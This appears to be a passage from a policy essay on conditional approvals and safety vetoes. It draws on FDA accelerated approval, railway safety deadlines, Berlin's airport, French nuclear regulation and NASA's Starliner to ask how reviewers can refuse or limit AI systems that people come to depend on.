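The older cases don't show how often overrides end in disaster, because they are as selective as the public record on AI developers. Public inquiries study flights that crashed, and journalists look for drugs that may have hurt people. But other Mk 2s flew with unverified software for years, and shuttles had flown with the flawed joint before Challenger. To estimate the risk for AI, someone would have to record overrides when officials make them, including those that seem to go well.

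## Do conditional and temporary approvals stay conditional?

When the FDA let banned factories keep shipping scarce drugs, it attached conditions, such as extra quality checks. Reviewers in many fields also attach conditions when they doubt a product but do not want to refuse it. A conditional approval can limit who uses the product, for what purpose and for how long, or it can let the maker sell now and finish the tests later. OpenAI, for example, let only a small group of testers use GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber functions.

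Limits on who may use a product tend to loosen, because each new group can point out that the last one caused no trouble. Limits on how it is used are hard to enforce. A hospital allowed to use a model to sort X-rays only at night will be tempted to leave it running in the morning. A time limit fails if officials keep extending it or tie it to an event with no date, as when British police kept using a biased face search system until a replacement was ready. Makers may never finish the required tests, since they are already selling the product. And users can obey every condition and still come to depend on the product so heavily during the trial that nobody can realistically take it away.

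### Drugs approved before the proof

American drug regulation has the longest record of approvals that require further tests later. In 1992 the FDA created *accelerated approval* for drugs that treat serious diseases. The U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* lets the agency rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as a scan or a laboratory result that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit to patients. The agency must also consider "the availability or lack of alternative treatments", so a lack of alternatives can count in a drug's favour from the start. In return, the company usually has to run a confirmatory trial while the drug is on sale.

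In 2022 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services checked how many of these trials were late. According to the resulting report, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, the FDA had granted 278 accelerated approvals by the end of 2021, and 104 of them still had unfinished trials. Thirty-five of those 104 (34%) had at least one trial past its original completion date, and four had trials between five and nearly twelve years late.

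The 35 are only about 13% of all 278 approvals, but the count leaves out trials that finished late and trials that are not yet due. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* examines cancer drugs that regulators approved on trials without a control group. In the United States, about a third of the confirmatory trials had more than five years to finish, so patients could take a drug for years without further proof that it works, even if the drug company missed no deadline.

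Companies have less reason to finish a trial quickly once the drug is on sale, since a failed trial could end the sales. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurers, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the 18 drugs with overdue trials. Approval can also make the trial harder to run, because patients who can get the drug from a pharmacy may not want to join a study that gives half of them something else.

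Delay can be a sign of problems with the drug itself. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that, among 102 cancer uses that eventually won regular approval, those with low benefit or safety concerns at the outset took longer. HHS OIG's *How FDA used its accelerated approval pathway raised concerns*, a later review of 24 drugs, found three that the FDA had approved despite concerns from its own reviewers or outside advisers. Two have since left the market, and the trial for the third is late.

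The approvals are not permanent in practice, since 13% have ended in withdrawal. But half of those withdrawals came after the start of 2021, so removal was rare for most of the programme's history.

### A drug that patients would not give up

The FDA approved midodrine in 1996 for people whose blood pressure drops when they stand up, which can make them faint. By 2009 about 100,000 Americans were taking it, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA Proposes Withdrawal of Low Blood Pressure Drug*, but its makers had not done the required studies. The FDA then set a timetable with enrolment targets. A year later, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues NOOH Proposing to Withdraw All Midodrine HCl Approvals* (2010), the agency concluded that no company had met the timetable and that, as far as it knew, nobody was running the studies, and it proposed to withdraw the drug.

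Doctors and patients objected. The American Society of Nephrology conceded that the companies had not done the studies, but urged the FDA to consider allowing midodrine indefinitely, because denying it to patients "without a viable alternative on the market would be a mistake". *Clinical benefit of midodrine hydrochloride in symptomatic orthostatic hypotension* explains that doctors had several other drugs to try, but that these had side effects and were not approved for the condition.

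Shire, which sold the original brand, had planned to take it off the market but decided to fight the withdrawal. The FDA said it would allow access while someone collected the data, according to BioCentury's *ProAmatine midodrine hydrocholride regulatory update*. It left both its withdrawal proposal and the condition in place but enforced neither. Midodrine was still on sale nine years later, when Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval* (2019) reported that studies after approval had failed to confirm a benefit. After more than 20 years, the FDA's condition had not settled whether the drug works, although the failure to confirm a benefit does not prove that it is useless.

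### What Congress changed

In December 2022 Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. Jacqueline Corrigan-Curay, an FDA official quoted by RAPS, said that the agency previously could not refuse a drug that met all the other criteria just because its trial had not started. The FDA can now use its strongest threat, keeping the drug off the market, before any patient depends on it.

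The FDA must also set the trial's conditions, which can include enrolment targets and a completion date, by the day of approval. According to Cooley's *FDORA changes to the FDA accelerated approval program* (2023), companies now report every six months instead of every year, and failing to pursue a required trial diligently is a prohibited act. If the company doesn't pursue the trial or the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw approval through a faster procedure. The company still gets an explanation, a meeting and a written appeal, and the public can comment.

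Early results are encouraging. Citeline's *FDORA Effect?* found that 10 of the 11 new products with accelerated approval in 2023 had confirmatory trials under way or completed. Pink Sheet's *US FDA says confirmatory trials should start before accelerated approval* reports that cancer drugs win full approval nearly two years sooner if the trial is already running. That gap may be partly because companies with better drugs or more money start their trials earlier. The FDA has also used the faster withdrawal procedure, first on the drug Pepaxto. In its *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2024*, the agency's own council judged the procedure an improvement, mainly because it saved staff time. It is too early to say whether the FDA would use the procedure on a drug that patients need as much as they needed midodrine.

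### A permission that ended after 79 days

On 28 March 2020 the FDA authorised the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine for patients in hospital with COVID-19. President Trump had promoted hydroxychloroquine as a "game changer" without evidence, according to Law360's *Malaria Meds Don't Cure Virus, May Hinder Gilead Drug* (2020). An emergency authorisation requires only a reasonable belief that a product may be effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The evidence included laboratory studies, a brief report on 100 patients in China and a French survey of 20.

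The FDA (2020) revoked the authorisation on 15 June. By then RECOVERY, a large British trial, had released preliminary results in which 25.7% of the 1,542 hospital patients given hydroxychloroquine had died, compared with 23.5% of the 3,132 given ordinary care. The difference could have been due to chance, but the investigators said the data ruled out any meaningful reduction in deaths. FDA scientists had also recalculated the doses and found them unlikely to work against the virus. The agency could revoke the authorisation as soon as the drugs no longer met the original test, without having to prove that they were killing people.

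The condition that doctors report what happened to each patient also failed almost completely. By late May the government had received reports on only 1,763 patients, although its stockpile had sent out about 2.4 million courses of treatment. Many of those courses may never have reached a patient, so the reporting rate is unknown. The reports would have been of little use anyway. Nearly 32% of the patients in them had died, but without a comparison group nobody could tell whether the drug had raised or lowered that figure.

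The authorisation therefore ended on time largely because researchers outside the agency ran a proper trial. The FDA had helped protect such research by limiting the drugs to patients who could not join a trial. Stopping was also easy because hospitals had added the drugs to ordinary care without dismantling anything, and patients already taking them could continue if their doctors thought it necessary. The government body that had requested the authorisation also asked the FDA to end it.

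### The railways' deadline

A safety deadline is much harder to enforce against a service that millions of people use every day. In 2008 a passenger train and a freight train collided in Los Angeles, killing 25 people. Congress then required many railways to install positive train control, which automatically slows or stops a train if the driver does not respond to a warning. The law gave the railways until 31 December 2015, in effect permitting them to run without it for seven years.

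By September 2015 no railway had met the requirements. The Government Accountability Office's *Positive Train Control* reported that 20 of the 29 railways it reviewed expected to be one to five years late. The delay was not entirely their fault. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Railroads, Shippers, Labor, and Retailers Agree that the Positive Train Control Deadline* (2015) explains that the communications regulator had stopped them from building radio masts for more than a year.

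The railways warned that they would halt services rather than run trains illegally. Amtrak, the national passenger railway, said it would suspend its national network by mid-December, according to Roll Call's *Railroad Shutoff Threats Complicate Train Technology Deadline* (2015). Water companies feared running out of chlorine. *Thune*, a speech by the Senate Commerce Committee's chairman, John Thune, gives the railways' reasons. Their insurance would not cover an accident if they knowingly broke a safety law, and their workers had a legal right to refuse to run the trains. Some people in Washington had assumed that railways that missed the deadline would pay fines and keep running.

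The railways wanted more time, so they had a reason to exaggerate. Nobody found out whether they would have stopped, because Congress gave in two months before the deadline. A law signed on 29 October moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed up to two more years for railways that met six criteria, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation.

The new deadline held. On 29 December 2020 the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that train control was working on all 57,536 required miles. The railways had more time and about $3.4 billion in public grants and loans, and they faced penalties along the way. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Background* records that in 2017 the regulator fined some railways for missing their 2016 installation targets. Such fines are a believable threat because the trains keep running. The regulator also had no power to extend the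 deadline beyond 2020, as GAO noted, so a late railway would have had to persuade Congress again. It is impossible to tell which of these differences mattered most.

The extension left passengers without full protection for up to five more years. In 2015 a speeding train had derailed in Philadelphia, killing eight people. GBH's *Few railroads on track to meet end of year safety deadline* (2015) reported that train control would have slowed the train. The derailment happened before the original deadline, so the extension did not cause it, but the delay left similar accidents possible.

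### How dependence grows during a trial

The country already depended on its railways when Congress set the deadline. With a new AI system, dependence can grow during the trial itself.

In the ambulance example, the system's expected harm was 20 a year, and the loss from switching it off was 5 a year with a fully staffed desk. Suppose the service starts a one-year trial of the system before anyone knows about the fault. The desk is fully staffed at first, but clerks leave and nobody trains new ones, so the annual loss from switching the system off rises by 5 every month. A case-by-case reviewer who discovers the fault after two months will remove the system, because the loss is 15 and the harm is 20. If the reviewer discovers it after six months, the loss is 35, so the reviewer will leave the system running.

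The two are equal after three months, so an evaluation delivered at the end of the year comes nine months too late, even if the service has kept to every condition. If the loss rose by only 1 a month, the reviewer would have 15 months. A credible trial has to produce evidence quickly or slow the growth of dependence, and preferably both.

### A six-month approval for a triage model

Suppose an emergency department sees 200 patients a day and is short of nurses to decide who should see a doctor first. It wants an AI model to rank the patients. The safety reviewer suspects that the model ranks some seriously ill patients too low but has too few test cases to be sure, so the reviewer approves it on four conditions. All the figures are illustrative, and a real hospital would have to set its own.

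| Condition | Term | If the hospital does not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The approval lasts 180 days. A fresh decision is due by day 150 | The model goes off on day 180 |
| Removal trigger | The model ranks fewer than eight seriously ill patients too low in each 30-day period, and the hospital records outcomes for at least 95% of patients | The model goes off within 24 hours |
| Cap on reliance | The model works on 30% of shifts, chosen at random, and no other hospital system uses its rankings | The hospital disconnects the other systems and returns to 30% |
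| Switch-off test | Once a month, staff turn the model off during a shift, and nurses keep the average wait for triage under 15 minutes | The model works on only 15% of shifts until the nurses pass |

Because its approval has an expiry date, this model stops unless someone approves it again, whereas midodrine stayed on sale while the FDA's proposal was pending. The new decision has to rest on the evidence from the trial, or it becomes a routine extension, as could happen with the one-year exceptions for suppliers in NSPM-11. A decision by day 150 gives the hospital a month to change its rosters. Without that month, the reviewer could have to choose, as Congress did in 2015, between an extension and a sudden loss of service. Any new version of the model also needs a new decision.

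The trigger depends on how many mistakes would be normal. On 30% of shifts, the model ranks about 60 patients a day. If 5% of them are seriously ill, it ranks about 90 seriously ill patients in 30 days. Suppose nurses rank 4% of these patients too low. A model that is just as good would make three or four such mistakes in 30 days on average, with about a 3% chance of making eight or more. Over the whole trial, it would have about a 16% chance of being switched off unnecessarily. A model that ranks 12% too low would have an 86% chance of reaching the trigger in any given 30 days. At 8%, the chance would be only 43%, although the model would probably reach the trigger at some point in the six months.

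A stricter trigger of six mistakes would raise that 43% to 74%, but a model as good as the nurses would then have a 63% chance of being removed unnecessarily during the trial. The reviewer has to choose between these errors before the trial starts, because afterwards the department will argue that any bad month was bad luck. The rule on missing outcomes matters just as much. Most doctors apparently failed to report on hydroxychloroquine, and without the rule, a hospital that similarly stopped counting mistakes would never reach the trigger.

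The cap limits the harm while the reviewer is learning. A model that misses 12% instead of 4% would wrongly rank about seven extra patients every 30 days if used on 30% of shifts, and 24 if used on all of them. The cap also slows the learning, because the model sees fewer patients. But the nurses stay in practice, and the shifts without the model provide the comparison group that the hydroxychloroquine reports lacked. The ban on links to other systems prevents a less visible dependence. If the software that assigns beds starts to use the model's rankings, switching off the model will disrupt the wards as well.

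The monthly test measures how well the department copes without the model, so the reviewer does not have to rely on the department's own account. In the ambulance example, such a test would have shown the loss rising from 5 to 10 to 15 while removal was still possible. The test could delay care for a sick patient, so the first few tests need extra nurses standing by. If the nurses fail a test, reducing the model's share of the work gives them more practice, whereas switching it off at once could leave patients waiting.

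The trigger could still be reached during a winter flu outbreak, just after a failed test. The hospital would then have to cover the model's shifts with overtime or agency nurses, and it should arrange and budget for them before the trial begins. This is expensive for a department that wanted the model because it was short of nurses. If the hospital cannot staff the other 70% of shifts, it cannot meet the conditions, and the reviewer has to refuse the model or find a named official who will accept the risk.

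## What makes a safety veto hold when the system is badly needed?

A hospital with too few nurses to meet the conditions for using its triage model will probably ask the reviewer for an exception. Whether the reviewer can still refuse depends on their authority and on what the hospital could use instead.

A safety veto is strongest when the body that holds it does not answer to the operator, when the operator cannot waive it, and when those who want to deploy the system must show that it is safe. It also helps if staff can put their objections on record and a named official must sign any override, because outsiders can then find out who knew of the danger and who accepted it. Few public cases test such rules under heavy pressure, but the case of Berlin's new airport comes close.

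### An airport without approved fire protection

Berlin Brandenburg Airport was due to open on 3 June 2012 and take over the flights from Tegel, the city's busiest airport. On 8 May, the airport company cancelled the opening because the terminal's fire protection would not be approved in time.

The system was supposed to raise the alarm in a fire, open or close the right doors and draw smoke out of the building, but its parts did not work together reliably. The company had hoped to open on time by posting several hundred people around the terminal to watch for fires and work the doors by hand, but the building authority of the local district, Dahme-Spreewald, did not accept this.

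The owners of Berlin Brandenburg Airport badly wanted it to open. The states of Berlin and Brandenburg each held 37% of the company, the federal government held the rest, and Berlin's mayor chaired the supervisory board. Even so, the airport did not receive its operating licence until May 2020, and it opened on 31 October that year, more than eight years late.

The project cost roughly €6 billion or more, compared with early plans of €2 billion to €3 billion. The refusal did not cause most of that increase. Engineers later found faults well beyond the fire controls, including badly laid cables, and contractors had to rebuild much of the smoke extraction system. The company would have had to pay for those repairs eventually. The refusal's own costs were the lost income from a working airport, the upkeep of an empty one, and claims from businesses that had prepared to move in June 2012.

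The company could not bypass the district office. It legally needed the office's approval to use the terminal, and even the plan for human fire-watchers required the office's consent. The company also had to demonstrate that the system worked, so the office did not have to estimate how likely a fire was.

The office was not fully independent, since it applied the building law of Brandenburg, which owned part of the airport. But it did not run the airport, receive its income or have responsibility for its timetable. An official who approved the terminal would also have had to answer for any deaths. Such deaths were plausible, since a fire at Düsseldorf airport had killed 17 people in 1996.

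Berlin also had a fallback in Tegel and the older airport at Schönefeld, which were crowded but still open and staffed, and passengers could use them for another eight years. The case is therefore weaker evidence that legal authority makes a veto hold than it first appears. If the fault had come to light a few weeks after Tegel closed, the office would have had to shut the main airport of a capital city, and it might have been more willing to accept the fire-watchers.

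### Making the operator prove its case

The French nuclear regulator, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), put the burden of proof on the operator of reactors that were already running. Doing so is harder than withholding a first approval, because people already rely on their electricity.

The problem was in the steam generators, the large heat exchangers that make steam for the turbines. Each has a bowl-shaped steel base that holds hot water from the reactor under pressure. Too much carbon makes the steel less tough, so a base could break suddenly. The safety case assumes that this cannot happen, so the reactors have no system designed to cope with it.

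EDF, which runs all of France's power reactors, had examined some of the suspect parts and argued in October 2016 that the others were similar. ASN rejected that argument in its *Décision no 2016-DC-0572* (2016). Many of EDF's assumptions had come into doubt since 2014. Parts at two reactors in Tricastin contained more carbon than EDF had predicted, and since nobody knew why, ASN could not rule out that unexamined parts were worse. It ordered EDF to test five reactors within three months, without waiting for their next refuelling stops, and to get its agreement before any restart.

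ASN had no proof that any of the five reactors was about to fail. If it had needed such proof, it could not have acted, because the measurements could only be taken on reactors that EDF had shut down. An outside reviewer of an AI model faces much the same problem when the developer controls all access to the model.

EDF did not oppose the decision. ASN had given it 72 hours to comment on the plan, and EDF wrote the day before the decision that it would do the tests. The case is good evidence that an operator cooperates with a regulator that holds this power, but it doesn't show what would have happened if EDF had resisted.

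### Spare reactors

ASN believes its authority alone is not enough to make a safety veto hold. In a May 2013 opinion, ASN (2013) argued that France needed enough spare electricity capacity to cope if several reactors had to stop at once because of a shared fault. ASN's *Éditorial du collège* (2017) reports that the carbon problem, a fault of this kind, potentially affected 18 reactors, five of which had to shut early for checks. ASN let them restart after seeing the results, with limits on how EDF could operate them. ASN concluded that the episode confirmed the need for spare capacity.

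Bernard Doroszczuk, who became ASN's chairman in 2018, explained the reasoning under oath to a parliamentary inquiry into France's energy independence. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 29* (2023), he said that without a margin, a decision about safety has to compete with the public interest in keeping the whole country supplied with electricity. Spare capacity prevents that competition.

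Antoine Armand, the member of parliament responsible for the inquiry's report, was puzzled that ASN, whose only task is safety, was giving advice on energy policy. He suggested that ASN would judge a reactor the same way regardless of how much electricity France could produce. Doroszczuk replied that ASN matches its decisions to the seriousness of the safety problem and considers no other interests.

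If that is right, spare capacity can affect only how other people react to ASN's decisions. Ministers have a reason to press the regulator or reduce its powers only when they face power cuts. A shortage may also influence a regulator who sincerely denies it, particularly on questions such as how soon to require a test. What happened in the winter of 2016 is consistent with ASN's argument but doesn't prove it, since ASN might have shut the same five reactors with no reserve.

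France had a harder test after the utility EDF found stress corrosion, a form of cracking, in safety pipework in late 2021. The problem could have affected every reactor in the country. No one could check the pipes without damaging them, so in the first half of 2022 EDF stopped about a dozen reactors and cut out pieces of pipe to examine. In July the nuclear safety regulator, ASN, accepted a plan that gave priority to 16 of the 56 reactors. ASN's president, Bernard Doroszczuk, said that a lack of qualified welders and materials slowed the restarts, and that ASN had never delayed EDF's work.

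These shutdowns went ahead while gas was scarce across Europe, which suggests that a safety decision can hold even when supply is short. Doroszczuk said ASN had been obliged to grant exemptions in the summer of 2022 so that power stations could keep running, but those exemptions concerned the stations' effect on rivers in hot weather, not the risk of a nuclear accident. A regulator under pressure may therefore hold firm on the gravest dangers while giving way on smaller ones.

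Spare capacity also stops protecting a veto when a fault affects too many units at once. Suppose a country has 60 similar reactors and needs 50 of them on the coldest day. It can shut five for checks, but if it has to shut 18, it will be eight short, and the regulator will face the competition that Doroszczuk described.

### A second way home

When NASA decided in 2024 not to bring astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams home in Boeing's Starliner, it had a ready substitute. The two had flown to the International Space Station in June on Starliner's first crewed flight. Five of its thrusters failed on the approach, and the spacecraft could not move forward to dock until four of them worked again.

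The crew were safe on the station, so NASA had eleven weeks to study the fault. The Space Review reported that at the start of August NASA still called Starliner its main option for the return. But NASA had also postponed the next flight of SpaceX's Dragon by about five weeks and was planning how Dragon could bring the two astronauts home instead.

On 24 August NASA (2024) announced that Starliner would return without its crew, explaining that uncertainty and a "lack of expert concurrence" did not meet its requirements for human spaceflight. Under this rule, disagreement among experts counts against flying. Thiokol's engineers faced the opposite rule the night before the Challenger launch, when they felt they had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

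Scientific American reported that NASA polled about a dozen of its offices and that all of them chose to return Starliner empty. Yet officials described the decision as very close, according to SpaceNews, and Ken Bowersox, who ran NASA's space operations, said it became clear to him only in the last week that the crew could not use the capsule. In a close decision, a good alternative can easily decide the outcome. NASA could compare Starliner with a second capsule that already carried crews regularly, while Boeing could judge only its own.

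To use the substitute, NASA gave up two of the four seats on the next Dragon flight, and the astronauts, who had packed for one or two weeks, did not get home until March 2025. But NASA could reject the spacecraft it doubted without leaving them stranded.

Starliner's safe landing in September 2024 doesn't mean the refusal was unnecessary. According to *We failed them*, The Space Review's account of the NASA investigators' report, another thruster failed on the way down. If that thruster's one remaining backup had failed too, a crew on board would have died.

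### The danger of wanting a second supplier

NASA could use Dragon in place of Starliner, but it wanted a second company able to carry astronauts in case Dragon was unavailable. In February 2026 NASA admitted that it had let this goal influence engineering and operational decisions, especially during and just after the flight. Aerospace America reported that the wish for two providers had at times overridden technical concerns.

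Starliner's thrusters had failed on its earlier uncrewed flights, and tests before 2019 had suggested that they could get hotter than their approved limits. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without solving the heat problem. Staff told the investigators of a belief that programme managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. The schedule made this worse, because for 41 months of the five years before the flight, a launch was planned less than six months away.

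Having a second supplier makes it easier to sustain a refusal of the first, but only once the second has passed its own review. Until then, the operator's wish for an alternative makes the second supplier harder to refuse. Each time NASA held Starliner back on safety grounds, it prolonged its dependence on SpaceX, so the refusal also seemed to set safety back in another way. The Pentagon was in a similar position when it accepted Grok while preparing to drop Claude.

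Wanting two suppliers is reasonable. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, criticised how this wish affected the Starliner programme but still argued that America benefits from having several ways to reach orbit. The benefit becomes a problem when it influences the estimate of the danger. Suppose engineers believe that a flight has a one in 100 chance of killing the crew, but report one in 300 because the programme needs a second spacecraft. The official who decides whether to fly then counts the value of a second spacecraft again, without knowing that it has already lowered the reported risk. Engineers should report the risk as they see it, and a named official should decide whether a second supplier is worth that risk.

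NASA's investigators found that another cause was the agency's limited knowledge of Starliner. NASA had bought the flights largely as a service and taken a "hands-off approach" at the start, so it did not know enough about the spacecraft to certify it with confidence. This applies to buyers of AI too, since a hospital or an army that uses a model over the internet usually knows far less about it than NASA knew about Starliner.

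### Dissent and signatures

An organisation can make a veto stronger by giving objections a definite effect. NASA did this in August 2024, when it treated disagreement among its experts as a reason not to fly. But reaching that decision was difficult. Investigators relied on 66 interviews, and some interviewees felt that NASA had to show that Boeing's Starliner capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. One described holding an opposing view as "pushing a rock uphill", and others recalled yelling.

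Confusion about who would decide added to the strain. The report found that two NASA programmes and Boeing had overlapping roles, according to SpaceQ. Meetings had no published agenda, so people attended all of them in case one proved decisive. NASA's safety advisory panel thought that formally declaring a mishap or a close call soon after docking would have made it much clearer who was responsible for deciding about the crew.

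NASA did not classify the case as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, until 2026. The category includes both the loss of Challenger and any accident that causes more than $2 million in damage, so the label alone does not show how close the crew came to dying. The classification is useful mainly because it puts the case in NASA's formal records, where later reviewers can find it.

It is better for a group to decide on a refusal and for one person to decide on an override. ASN wants to keep taking its decisions collectively, so that none rests on one person. Three commissioners signed the decision on the five reactors. An operator that wants to change such a decision has to persuade several people, and no commissioner has to bear all the pressure alone. But if a whole committee accepts the risk of an override, each member can say that the others were satisfied.

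Requiring a signature does not stop anyone determined to go ahead. A named official released the Chinook Mk 2 although the military's testers had advised against it. Signing may make an official read the file more carefully, and an inquiry then knows whom to question. But it achieves little if the file understates the danger. The investigators found that NASA's acceptance of the thruster risk mischaracterised how severe the heat problem was.

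A useful record of risk acceptance would therefore contain the reviewer's objection in the reviewer's own words, the official's reply, the evidence that would change the official's mind, and an expiry date. For an AI system, it should also identify the exact version of the model, because the developer may replace it a month later.

### Which outside bodies can stop an AI deployment?

Of the newest outside checks on AI developers, only the European Commission's powers can stop a deployment. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Articles 92 and 93, it can evaluate a model and then ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

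The Commission does not answer to the developers, and they cannot waive its decisions. Its position on the burden of proof is weaker than that of ASN or the Berlin building office, because developers do not need its permission to release a general-purpose model, and the model stays on sale until the Commission finds grounds to act. By the time the Commission has finished an evaluation and can restrict or withdraw a model, thousands of businesses may depend on it. The Commission has also had this power for only a few months, so there is little record of its use to judge it by.

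Illinois has a law on audits of AI developers, which put an outsider's findings on record for customers, insurers or officials who may act on them. But auditors do not license a developer's products, so an audit serves as a warning and cannot by itself block a model's use. It could contribute to a veto if a buyer had a policy of not using any model whose developer had failed an audit.

The White House accord of September 2026 has even less legal force, because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The companies that signed it agreed to internal controls and an outside auditor. A company that breaks its promise may lose some public trust, but that matters least when its customers have no alternative.

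In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. These evaluators might see a fault before release, including in models that only employees use, and could record objections that staff are afraid to make. But the developer invites them in and still decides what to release. To turn the pledge into a veto, a company would have to give the evaluators a binding right to withhold approval, in a contract it could not cancel while a review was open.

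American security agencies rely more on officials inside the government. As Nguyen and Horowitz explain, NSPM-11 moves testing of the most advanced models from a civilian standards institute to the agencies that will use them. Commanders and agency heads are accountable for the results. An identifiable official could then sign for every accepted risk, and testers inside an agency can work with secret data. However, the tester and the user may report to the same person, as the police forces and their council in effect did when they reversed the restriction on face searches.

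Nguyen wants Congress to write the testing rules into law and to pay for independent evaluation, which would make both harder to drop. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, approves of holding commanders accountable but argues that such a system works only if the people who enforce it respect institutional checks and balances.

### Keeping a second AI supplier ready

An organisation that buys AI can protect its own reviewers without waiting for a regulator, but it needs a substitute that can start before the loss of service does serious harm. NASA had months, because its astronauts could live on the station. A hospital's triage desk has perhaps an hour, so a contract that promises a replacement within six weeks does not protect a reviewer there.

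The most obvious substitute is another company's model. It should pass its safety review before anyone needs it and do some real work every week. Dragon was useful to NASA in 2024 because it was already carrying crews. A hospital could give the second model a tenth of its cases, which would show whether the connection works and let staff learn the model's typical mistakes. The hospital would need a second contract, a second review and more staff training.

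Products from two suppliers may have the same flaw. The steam generator parts that worried ASN came from two manufacturers, Creusot Forge in France and the Japan Casting and Forging Corporation. Both had made parts with too much carbon, so buying from both had not protected EDF. Models from different AI developers may also share flaws, because developers often train them on much of the same text and with similar methods.

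Suppose two models each have a 10% chance of failing a safety review. If their faults are unrelated, the hospital has no usable model in 1% of cases. Now suppose half of the faults in either model come from something the two share. When the first model fails, the second then fails 55% of the time, so the hospital has no usable model in 5.5% of cases. The second supplier still reduces that risk from 10%, but by a little under half rather than the nine tenths the hospital may have expected.

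An organisation can reduce the risk that a substitute fails along with the original system by choosing one that works differently. For some tasks, a simple scoring rule or an older statistical program will do. It may perform worse than a language model in ordinary use, but it is unlikely to fail for the same reason. Reviewers can also test both systems on the same difficult cases and count how often both go wrong, which is a better guide to this risk than the number of suppliers.

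A backup also has to be large enough for all the operators who would need it at once. Suppose 600 clinics use one model, and each has a contract to switch to the same second provider in an emergency. That provider has spare computing capacity for only 150 of them. Every clinic can truthfully tell its reviewer that it has a fallback, but if a regulator withdraws the first model, 450 clinics will have none. ASN addressed this problem in its 2013 opinion by asking for enough capacity to replace several reactors at once. For AI, only a body with information about many operators, such as a regulator or a large insurer, could calculate how much backup capacity is needed.

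### Older versions and interchangeable connections

An older version of the same model is often the quickest substitute, as it was when OpenAI brought back the previous GPT-4o. But a customer who uses a model over the internet can count on this only if the contract requires the developer to keep the old version available, for example until 90 days after the customer has approved its replacement. If the new version then fails review, the customer can keep using the old one in the meantime.

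But the older version may be more dangerous than the new one. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused far fewer forbidden cyber requests than GPT-6 Astra. A customer who rejected Astra because of its hacking ability and went back to GPT-5.6 Sol would have a less capable model that was easier to misuse. Substitutes from other companies may also be more dangerous. If a reviewer refuses a model with an expected harm of 20 and the operator switches to one with an expected harm of 30, the refusal has made people less safe. The reviewer therefore needs to run the same tests on the fallback, preferably before refusing the main system.

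An operator can make models easier to swap by putting a layer of its own software between the model and its other systems, so that data such as hospital records or maps passes through the same channel whichever model is in use. Such a layer would probably have sped up disconnecting Claude from the Pentagon's other software, but would have done little to shorten the security reviews or the retraining.

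### Practising without the model

When every available model is flawed, a manual procedure is the only fallback that still works, but staff gradually lose the ability to carry it out if nobody uses it. Suppose a department has 40 nurses who can sort patients without AI, a quarter of them leave each year, and nobody teaches the skill to their replacements. After three years, about 17 of those nurses remain. The procedure is still in the department's handbook, so a reviewer who reads it there would conclude that the fallback exists.

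Regular practice, like the monthly switch-off test in the triage trial, prevents this. If staff work without the model on one shift in 20, the department loses only about 5% of the time the model saves. Staff should practice on busy days as well as quiet ones, since a procedure that works on a Sunday morning may fail during a flu outbreak.

Managers will be tempted to cancel practice shifts when staff are short. In the ambulance example, the operator closed its manual desk because it cost money to keep and there was no penalty for closing it. A manual fallback therefore needs a penalty for neglecting it, such as a rule that the AI system's approval lapses if the department misses two practice shifts in a row. The fallback and the reviewer's authority then depend on each other. The rule keeps staff in practice, but without a working fallback, a lapse would shut down emergency care and so would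 not last long.

### What a legislature can undo

Lawmakers can override any safety veto by changing the law. Congress postponed the railways' deadline for automatic train control two months before it was due, and the regulator could not stop it. Brandenburg's parliament could have changed the building law that kept the Berlin terminal closed. When Doroszczuk gave evidence in January 2023, the French Senate was already considering a bill to simplify the procedures for building nuclear power stations.

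It is partly right that an elected parliament can override a safety veto. It may decide that a country needs electricity or trains more than a particular safeguard, and voters can hold its members responsible. A vote in parliament is also slower and more public than a telephone call to a reviewer. A veto in a statute therefore gives more protection than one in a company policy or a departmental memo, which the people who want to deploy the system may be able to rewrite in an afternoon. Even a few months' delay can be enough time to repair a model or bring in a substitute.

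A government can also keep a veto in law but deny the reviewer the resources to use it. ASN depends on an outside institute for much of its technical analysis, and Doroszczuk told parliament that ASN did not control the budget for that work. The institute sometimes lacked the staff to do everything ASN asked, so some reviews took longer. ASN had already warned in its 2017 editorial that it and the institute had received too few extra posts for the work ahead. When reviews are slow, operators can blame the reviewer, which strengthens their case for an exemption from the legislature.

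## When is it right to use a system that failed its safety review?

Having the authority to override a safety veto or warning does not make a legislature, hospital director or general right to do so. Whether they are right depends largely on how the system failed its review. The laboratory that tested the British police's face search found a specific fault, so the police chiefs knew roughly what would go wrong. The testers of the Chinook's engine software could say only that nobody had shown it to be safe, so the size of the risk was unknown.

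### When the existing method is worse

Refusing a system leaves people with the method they already have, which may be more dangerous. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 stroke patients a year and its doctors miss 12% of the strokes at first. An AI system misses 8%, but the safety standard allows only 5%, so the reviewer refuses it. The hospital then misses 40 more strokes a year than it would have with the system. Those patients are hurt as badly as they would be if a machine had missed their strokes, but nobody will hold an inquiry into their cases, because nobody can tell which of them the system would have caught.

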